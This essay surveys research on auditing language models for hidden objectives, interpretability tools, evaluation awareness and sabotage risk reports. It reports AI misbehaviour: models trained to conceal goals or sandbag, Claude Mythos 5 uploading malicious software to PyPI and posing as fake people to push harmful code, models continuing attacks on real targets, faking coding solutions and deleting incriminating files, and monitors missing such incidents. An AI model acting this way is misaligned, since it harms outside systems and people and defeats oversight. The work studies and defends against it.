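In an auditing game, the organisers train a flaw into a model and ask investigators to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential one in 2025, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Its training data included invented research documents about 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it.

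Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say those successes depended heavily on access to the training data. Even SAEs may have worked partly as a way to search the data. In a later version with automated investigators, an SAE helped only if its own training text included the invented documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game without access to the training data. Their investigator, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, in some runs, use a natural-language autoencoder (NLA). Anthropic reports that the agent found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs with the NLA and in under 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Of these games, this one provides the clearest evidence that reading activations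 can supply a lead that conversation rarely does.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Reports that relied on the model's internals got too little credit under the original grading instructions, so the researchers added a clause to correct this. The change was reasonable, but it favoured the tool they were testing. They also knew from earlier work which layer of the model to examine, and NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. When the agent could search the collection of text that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

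Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) tested tools on a wider range of flaws. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents about it. The researchers then trained the models not to disclose their behaviours. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and succeeded if any was right.

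| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Results of a standard set of automated behavioural tests | 30.9% |
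| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

The agent found one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. With either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16. In another model, which faked solutions to impossible coding problems, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent still failed to ask the right questions. Steering towards honesty created false leads because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit.

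The agent had ten guesses, so AuditBench mainly measures how well a tool suggests where to look. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include benign models. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined three versions of Claude that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign versions. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so their behaviour could reveal the sabotage. The sample was also very small, so the 95% confidence intervals include a detection rate as low as 29% and a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

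Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 also describes a test of its automated behavioural audit. The audit identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had instructed an older Claude model to show. One of the three it missed was deliberate underperformance on research, which can look like a lack of ability.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute built a game in which some models deliberately underperformed. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, black-box access was not enough to identify those models. A model that imitates a weaker one well enough produces the same transcripts, so auditors have good reason to ask for white-box access.

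### A test on behaviour that nobody planted

Auditors of real models often start with an odd behaviour and want to know its cause. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help auditors find it. They built an automated system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), that finds surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and measures what changes it.

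In one example, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum. It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had misled the model.

CHIVE collects 30 answers to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real users. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out surprising behaviours, and writes a yes-or-no question to define each one. An agent then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new answers for each. Another model applies the same question to every answer, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit. A judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation of the behaviour.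 An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the models that carry it out.

From each investigation, the researchers took up to two edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and up to two that had changed it by no more than 15. The agent had considered the ineffective edits promising enough to test, so a predictor could not dismiss them as obviously irrelevant. They removed cases with vague explanations, results that did not recur, or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 cases for Gemma.

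A second agent then had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. It saw the original conversation and a description of the edit, and in some runs it could query one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an NLA, an SAE and an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations). Karvonen and colleagues chose them because all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The agent could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because either would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

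The table gives each agent's AUROC, the measure that AxBench used for detection.

| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript. The researchers got the same result when they allowed more queries, switched to a second model, Qwen3-8B, or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. The NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions significantly worse, so a tool that merely fails to help one auditor can make another less accurate.

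### Why the tools did not help

Karvonen and colleagues examined NLA descriptions for 479 prompt edits that changed the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two as cause and effect in only three cases.

Less direct clues were more common, appearing for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones. Alone, they predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.60, so they contained some information. But adding them to the transcript-based prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001. The NLA was like a probe in the release example that flags the same models as a test the reviewer already has.

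The descriptions also made the agent more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones. The two changes roughly cancelled out.

The NLA descriptions misled the agent in one case and helped it in another. In the first, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, so the agent reading them wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The agent with only the transcript had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else. In the second case, Gemma misexplained a fragment of code, and the agent at first blamed the surrounding text. The NLA descriptions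 contained the same wrong explanation at every point and didn't mention the surrounding text, which correctly suggested that Gemma had memorised the explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues do not conclude that the tools are worthless. They point out that, in practice, Anthropic uses the tools on questions that no prompt edit can settle, and on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Such behaviour may be represented more clearly in the activations. Investigators can also concentrate on cases where the output is unusually specific, whereas CHIVE averages over all cases. Some of CHIVE's edits may also have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

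Published audits often make claims about what a model recognised, not about what would have changed its behaviour, but the two are hard to separate. For example, one system card reported that a model viewed its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have held back if it had viewed the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and ideally testing them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest that audits state which findings were already visible in the transcript, because most published case studies don't.

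These results are compatible with the NLA's success in the hidden-objective game. Training a model narrowly to have a flaw tends to leave traces in its activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. If a model mentions chocolate and its activations refer to reward models, an investigator can see that the second idea didn't come from the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name of an input, and the auditor had to work out which part mattered. The tools may therefore be better at revealing content unrelated to the prompt than at identifying causes within it. It is unclear whether a naturally misaligned model would more closely resemble the narrowly trained models or the CHIVE cases.

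An auditor could also train the model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did this with CHIVE's results, and the trained models predicted their behaviour about as accurately as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same transcripts. But a different model trained on the same data predicted it just as well, so the experiment gives no evidence that the models drew on special knowledge of their own internal states. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also uses CHIVE to produce training data.

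### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began its answer, often before the prompt contained any plausible hint of that language. They suspected the cause was training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

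The auditors got the lead from the NLA and confirmed it in the training data, so the invented details that NLA descriptions often contain did not matter here. But they may not have needed the NLA. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 put faulty translation data first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 had it in its first three guesses in 6 of 10. For three other NLA case studies, the models named the published cause within three guesses at least 80% of the time.

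This comparison may make the quicker method look better than it is, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. The early appearance of Russian in the activations could also have helped the auditors choose which hypothesis to check first. Still, an auditor can get a list of guesses in minutes, so a fair test of an NLA would compare its output with that list.

In a second case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the auditors wanted to know whether this was deception. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the auditors concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

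A separate method, which traces how features influence an answer, supported the first part of this account. The second part is weaker because it relies on the NLA finding no sign of deception earlier in the text, and the NLA's detection rate for plans to deceive is unknown. An auditor could test the account by giving the model problems too hard to solve without the tool and checking whether it then reported the tool's result.

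The audit also used NLAs to look for unspoken evaluation awareness. Nobody can observe this directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA measure changed as it should. It was generally higher on tests than in real use. It also rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered the model the other way. Making the prompts more realistic left the measure the same or lowered it.

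These checks support using the measure to compare tests, for example to decide which one to rewrite first, but a low score does not prove that the model was unaware. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long answer.

METR (2026) raised the same concern about the whole audit. It disagreed with Anthropic's report mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment had been. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says the company did not understand its models' internal states well enough to draw a definitive conclusion from them, so the report also relied on the model's training, its limited abilities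 and its similarity to earlier models.

### Investigating an incident

An auditor who investigates an incident already knows where to look and mainly needs to find out why the model acted as it did. In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

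In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

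Most of the evidence for the revised account came from the model's behaviour. Investigators showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement about 1% of the time. The investigators also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the upload about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from uploading the software by the original route. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that it had acted recklessly.

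Anthropic also examined the model's activations. The model's written reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the NLA descriptions suggested that the environment was real. A simpler tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found signs of doubt slightly more often in such passages than in similar ones (11.6% of positions compared with 8.2%).

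NLA descriptions of the model's answers to later questions sometimes referred to "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless, so the descriptions may only have summarised that text. Anthropic called the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It trusted written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods.

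The investigation of a second model included a better control. That model often said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. In 10 of 210 such answers, the NLA's output consistently suggested rationalisation. The investigators found no reliable sign of it in the control answers, where the model acknowledged that the target was real and stopped. This makes the signal harder to dismiss, although it was absent from 95% of the answers where the model carried on.

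The internal evidence probably did not change what Anthropic did next. For example, Anthropic added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, and the incidents alone were enough reason to do that. The activations could matter more for deciding whether the model had misled itself or knowingly written something false, since the two faults may need different training, but the activations were too ambiguous to show which had happened.

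The incidents also show that a clean audit report can be weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and could not be solved within the rules. Measuring how often auditors detect planted flaws would not have revealed that gap.

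### Looking for bias by steering

Steering could help an auditor test a model for bias. Suppose a model recommends which job applicants to interview. A black-box auditor can change the name on an application from a man's to a woman's and see whether the recommendation changes. A white-box auditor can instead find a direction in the activations that represents gender, add it while the model reads the unchanged application, and see whether the recommendation changes. This might reveal a bias that depends on subtler cues, such as hobbies or a career break, which are hard to swap without altering the applicant's qualifications.

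The result is difficult to interpret on its own because the direction may also represent other things, such as occupation, and a strong push can disrupt the model's judgement in general. Pushing equally hard in a random direction is a useful control, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used when they altered a model's representation of which answers would earn a reward. Even a result that passes this control shows only that the model reacts to an artificial change in its activations, not how often gender affects its decisions about real applicants.

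An auditor could therefore use steering to decide where to look, then confirm the bias with matched applications. If swapping the names has already shown a large difference in recommendations, steering is unlikely to change the auditor's conclusion, though it may help the developer find a remedy.

### What outside auditors can examine

Even outside auditors with white-box access may find that NLAs require too much computation. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 specialised processors, and training one for the largest commercial models would take far more computation. Running an NLA on every part of a transcript becomes impractical when the transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens, and the incidents at Anthropic each involved at least ten hours of activity.

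Much outside auditing relies on behaviour instead. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would try to sabotage safety research when playing a research assistant at an AI company in simulated scenarios. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate the cybersecurity incidents, with access to transcripts from beyond the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention weights or activations.

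Lacking access to a model's internals may limit outside auditors less than it seems. The strongest evidence about the incidents came from rerunning edited transcripts, which requires the original transcripts and the exact version of the model but not its activations. The hidden-objective game suggests that training data can also be more useful to an auditor than internals. The case for access to internals is still clearest when auditors are checking for deliberate underperformance.

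If the developer runs the tools and hands over the results, an outside auditor has to trust both the tools and the developer's choice of what to report. The auditor could check both by including some models with planted flaws and some without among those tested, and not telling the developer's staff which are which. This would also provide the detection and false-alarm rates needed to interpret a clean report.

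### When written reasoning reveals less

The results of comparing interpretability with transcripts could change as transcripts become less informative. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

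Written reasoning can also mislead the systems that read it. Anthropic found that its newer monitors for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

As this baseline gets worse, an interpretability tool can provide more uplift without becoming more accurate. But a worse baseline would not necessarily reverse the CHIVE result. In the main experiments, the models answered without first writing out any reasoning, so the agent with only the transcript already had just the prompt and answer to work from. The loss would be greater in investigations like Anthropic's, where reading the model's reasoning was the primary method. Auditors could still edit a transcript, rerun the model and measure what it does, even if it doesn't explain its actions. However, a model that recognises the edited transcript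 as a test may act differently.

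## Reviewers deciding whether to release a model

Release reviewers seldom run interpretability tools themselves. They more often read other people's findings in a system card or risk report, alongside test scores, transcript excerpts and the record of earlier models. To judge what the interpretability evidence contributed, a reviewer can ask whether the release decision or the stated level of risk would have been different without it.

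This removal test has four possible results. The evidence may have changed the decision. It may have changed only how the reviewer interpreted other evidence, such as a behavioural test. It may have added support to a conclusion that already had enough, or it may have had no visible effect.

The quality of the other evidence partly determines which of these applies. The reviewer in the release example starts with a 10% chance of a defect and should release a model only if the chance is below 4.8%. Suppose the model passes behavioural tests that catch 40% of defects and never raise a false alarm. The chance falls to 6.3%, so the reviewer should hold the model. If a study of the model's internals also finds nothing, and the tests and study together catch 60% of defects, the chance falls to 4.3% and the reviewer should release it. But if the tests alone caught 70% of defects and adding the study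 raised that to 80%, the study would only lower the chance from 3.2% to 2.2%, and the reviewer would release the model either way.

A result can be relevant to a release decision even if it fails the removal test. If a reviewer would have blocked the release had the model's internals looked concerning, checking them was worthwhile even if they looked fine and the decision stayed the same. But developers rarely publish which results would have stopped a release, so outsiders can usually judge only the actual result.

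### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed public case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic tested it on 100 artificial honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave while apparently unobserved. According to its system card, Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of them, but in over 80% it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. The model may be well behaved in general, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

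Anthropic had one way to look for unspoken recognition that did not involve activations. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the scores from Sonnet 4.5 and those from its predecessor, Sonnet 4:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

α controls how much of the change from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is applied: −1 gives Sonnet 4, 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, and 1 doubles the change. In one honeypot, the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 began by analysing the business problem, while the amplified version first said that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Reviewers can use the method to find a tendency to recognise tests, but not to measure how much that tendency improves the model's behaviour.

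To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers steered the model along 14 directions in its activations that they had some reason to connect with evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features. Four of these had become more active on misalignment tests during training, and had labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The researchers found the other six features by less systematic methods, such as looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test. The last four directions came from pairs of short texts. For example, the researchers took the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

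They then pushed the model's activations away from these directions at every token and reran the tests. A weak push had little effect and a strong one made the model produce nonsense, so they adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without serious damage. They left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions by Sonnet 4.5 | Misaligned actions by Sonnet 4.5 when steered | Misaligned actions by Sonnet 4 |
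|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, every direction made the model mention tests less often, but only some made it misbehave. With most directions, the model misbehaved either never or 1% to 5% of the time. The 8–9% misbehavior rate is the highest from many attempts, so it may overstate the effect of even the strongest direction.

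Strong steering in any direction might make a model behave erratically. As a control, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features, scaled to the same size as the other SAE features. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less and led to no misaligned actions. This control works well for the ten SAE directions being tested but less well for the four from paired texts, which the researchers scaled differently. Steering with one of those four produced the card's example of a model deleting incriminating files. The model didn't discuss the deletion first, which Anthropic calls unusual. One explanation Anthropic offers is that the steering had impaired the model's reasoning.

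The random features also can't show that the steering specifically removed evaluation awareness. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" might help a model notice a fraudulent email in ordinary use, so suppressing it could make the model more gullible instead of less aware of tests. Anthropic also considers whether some directions combine test awareness with good behaviour. It thinks this is unlikely because the paired texts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't appear to represent ethics, but it can't rule it out.

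The researchers also steered the model, less strongly, during longer automated audits using 50 prompts. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature, for example, led the model to train a system on user data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Most of the increase in bad behaviour came from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own. The strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced.

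In a final check, without steering, the researchers collected ten answers to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, which mentioned tests less often. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training was only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. The features therefore seem somewhat connected to the model's natural behaviour but explain little of it.

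### What the steering result did to confidence in the tests

The steering result gave reviewers a reason to trust the perfect honeypot score less, because some of the good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test. It also helped them judge roughly how much less, since even under the most effective steering, the model took misaligned actions on fewer than one prompt in ten. Anthropic points out that this rate was still below Sonnet 4's.

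The comparison between steered Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 is weak on the honeypots, because 9 misaligned actions in 100 and 11 in 100 could easily differ by chance. It is much stronger on research sabotage, where steered Sonnet 4.5 stayed at a few percent and Sonnet 4 was above 40%. Sonnet 4's published rates were measured without steering. If it also recognised some of the tests, those rates understate its tendency to misbehave, and correcting them would make Sonnet 4.5 look better by comparison. But steering may not have removed all of Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, in which case its rates are too low as well.

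Steering had a larger effect on the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, and some directions raised its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests, although test recognition probably accounts for some of the improvement. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* likewise says the results don't suggest that the model is secretly misaligned.

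Even without the steering, a reviewer would have known to distrust the honeypots, because the model mentioned tests so often. Anthropic made a similar judgement from transcripts about a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Previous system cards had reported results on three families of extreme scenarios, in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for financial crimes. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model had clearly recognised tests in all three. Anthropic assumed that the model also knew it was being tested when it didn't say so.

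Transcripts were therefore enough to show that a test was unreliable, but not to estimate what the model would have done if it had not recognised the test. Steering provided an estimate, which changed how reviewers could read the behavioural evidence but probably did not change the decision to release. Anthropic based its favourable verdict on all its assessments taken together, and described Sonnet 4.5 as very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. It concluded mainly that it needed more realistic tests. It added that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived scenarios would probably not be enough to predict what the model does in real ones.

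Researchers could check the accuracy of such estimates on models whose behaviour outside tests they already know. Hua, who later worked on one of METR's reviews, describes a project that trained models to act differently in evaluations. If steering such a model makes it act as it does in ordinary use, reviewers have more reason to trust the method. As with planted flaws in auditing games, though, success on a specially trained model doesn't guarantee success on one that learned to recognise tests without its developers intending it.

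### The risk report on Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic was using steering routinely. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 calls evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for Anthropic's alignment assessments, and reports that most of the evaluations its argument depended on were run both with and without steering. The section describing these runs does not give the misbehaviour rates for either condition, so readers can't compare them as they could with the Sonnet 4.5 card.

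Steering was one of seven measures Anthropic took to deal with the problem. The company also put the model in settings copied from real internal use, rejected unrealistic messages from the automated auditor, and observed the model during training and early use by staff. Anthropic thought these measures were enough to manage the risk at the model's level of ability. Without the steering runs, the other six would remain, including the observations of real use, which do not depend on making an artificial scenario convincing.

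Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks examining the model without a fixed question. Anthropic thinks they would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. It does not think they would have caught a dangerous tendency that appeared only in contexts they had not studied.

The report argues that the model has no misaligned goals active in many contexts because Anthropic's normal training is unlikely to produce them, the assessment found none, and the model could not have hidden them from such an assessment. The investigation of the model's internals supports the last two claims. Anthropic assumes that some misalignment confined to a few contexts may exist, and relies more on security, monitoring and the model's limited abilities to address it. Without the evidence from internals, the case against misaligned goals active in many contexts would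 therefore be weaker, but the case for misalignment confined to a few would be almost unchanged.

The loss would also matter more for some routes to catastrophe than for others. The report describes eight routes and rates how much protection against each comes from the model's lack of inclination to cause harm and how much comes from monitoring. For example, a model could deliberately do slightly poor work on a lot of safety research. Anthropic rates monitoring as weak protection against this, because each piece of poor work looks like an ordinary mistake, so it relies strongly on the model's lack of inclination to cause harm. Evidence about that inclination, including evidence from the model's internals, matters most for this route. It matters less for the model copying itself out of the company, because Anthropic also expects a high chance of detection and limited harm.

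Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The interpretability evidence seems to have supported this conclusion but not decided it. Anthropic writes that the risk could increase substantially if any one of four things changed substantially: its expectations before training, its alignment findings, its safeguards or its capability findings. Interpretability contributes mainly to the alignment findings, where behavioural tests and observations of real use provide most of the evidence.

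Anthropic also published the report after the launch, so the public version could not have influenced it. The company had promised such a report for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult judgements about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Readers of the report could still decide whether to accept the stated risk level and, in principle, whether the model should stay in use.

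### METR's review of the risk report

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated February 11 and March 3. In the second version, Anthropic revised its argument in response to METR's comments but did not change the level of risk it stated. METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from its second review.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates each of the company's main claims. METR agreed that the alignment assessment had found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, but was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. It expected models to recognise the assessment's artificial scenarios, and thought the results would not be very informative until someone had investigated how often this happened and how it affected behaviour.

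Anthropic had reported running the tests with and without steering, which is one way to investigate the effects of evaluation awareness. METR's list of disagreements doesn't mention those runs or the person-weeks of work on internals. METR still recommended that Anthropic investigate the presence and effects of evaluation awareness, so the steering evidence evidently had not settled the matter. METR had received an unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It doesn't list activations or steering results among this material, so it may have had little basis for judging this part of the case.

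METR (2025) had already doubted, in its review of Anthropic's previous sabotage report, that a model's simple reasoning about evaluation awareness would be visible. A method that does not depend on what the model writes could help with this problem, provided reviewers could examine its results.

METR did agree that the overall risk was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In effect, METR applied the removal test to the deployment record and found that the record mattered. It made no similar statement about interpretability.

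METR thought the arguments about three of the eight routes to catastrophe were weaker than Anthropic suggested, because they relied on the alignment assessment. The three routes were slightly poor safety research, the poisoning of future models' training data, and the sabotage of government decisions. Anthropic relied more on the model's lack of inclination to cause harm for these routes than for the others, so better evidence from the model's internals would have been most useful here.

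METR's other major objection was to Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited autonomous abilities, which came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. In the end, none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but five had at first thought this was likely or already possible and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. This evidence probably mattered more to the stated risk level than the work on internals, since many of Anthropic's arguments relied on the model being too limited to carry out a complex plan undetected.

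### Later models and a higher risk level

Anthropic continued to publish evidence from internals with its next models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, lists white-box analyses alongside tests of whether the model favoured its own work and whether it could evade safeguards. Anthropic's accompanying risk update, from April 2026, begins its argument with experience of earlier models, monitoring of training and the model's relevant capabilities, such as keeping secrets. Most of that evidence would still hold without the white-box analyses, so they probably again served as corroboration.

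Anthropic also began to assess several models together. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on sabotage structured much like the report on Opus 4.6. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* replaces this section with a longer argument about misalignment, mainly concerning Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. One of its eight main claims is that severe misalignment that is active across many contexts and unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it. The first three concern earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, and the training of the models in question. The fourth is that such misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment.

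If interpretability had the same role as in the report on Opus 4.6, it supported the fourth of these claims, alongside the behavioural tests. Removing it would then weaken one of four supports for one of eight claims. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, so any evidence it had from the model's internals was not enough to rule that out.

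The August report raised the stated level of risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), and the same increase appeared a month later in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card. Interpretability may have helped Anthropic understand the cybersecurity incidents behind the increase, but raising the level would have made sense without it.

Some of the other evidence may have become less reliable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that models' written reasoning was exposed to grading pressure during training, which gives reviewers less reason to take it at face value.

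METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of what Anthropic would need to rule out misalignment with confidence. On this reasoning, a reviewer could ignore the evidence from the models' internals and still accept the stated risk level. If models became capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reviewer could no longer do this, because the conclusion would depend on whether the models were inclined to cause one.

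A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much more data but addressed a different question, the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold. Activations have little bearing on that disagreement, which depends on how much research had sped up.

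METR may be able to examine the misalignment evidence more closely in future. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic has given METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have, for use in safety reviews. The October reviewers began work before that agreement and did not benefit from it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks, now has sections on how the company selects outside reviewers and what access they get. If METR's access includes the tools for steering, it could choose its own directions and controls and repeat the important tests.

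### A dispute that steering could help to settle

When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model posed as several people to pressure a real software developer to accept harmful code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models had improved through training or were more aware of being evaluated, which would be a good question for METR to start with.

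A release reviewer needs to know whether training improved the models or only made them better at recognising tests. If the models improved, the good results should carry over to real use, and the reviewer can give them full weight. Otherwise, the results are almost no evidence of how the models will behave outside a test. Transcripts may not show which explanation is right, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

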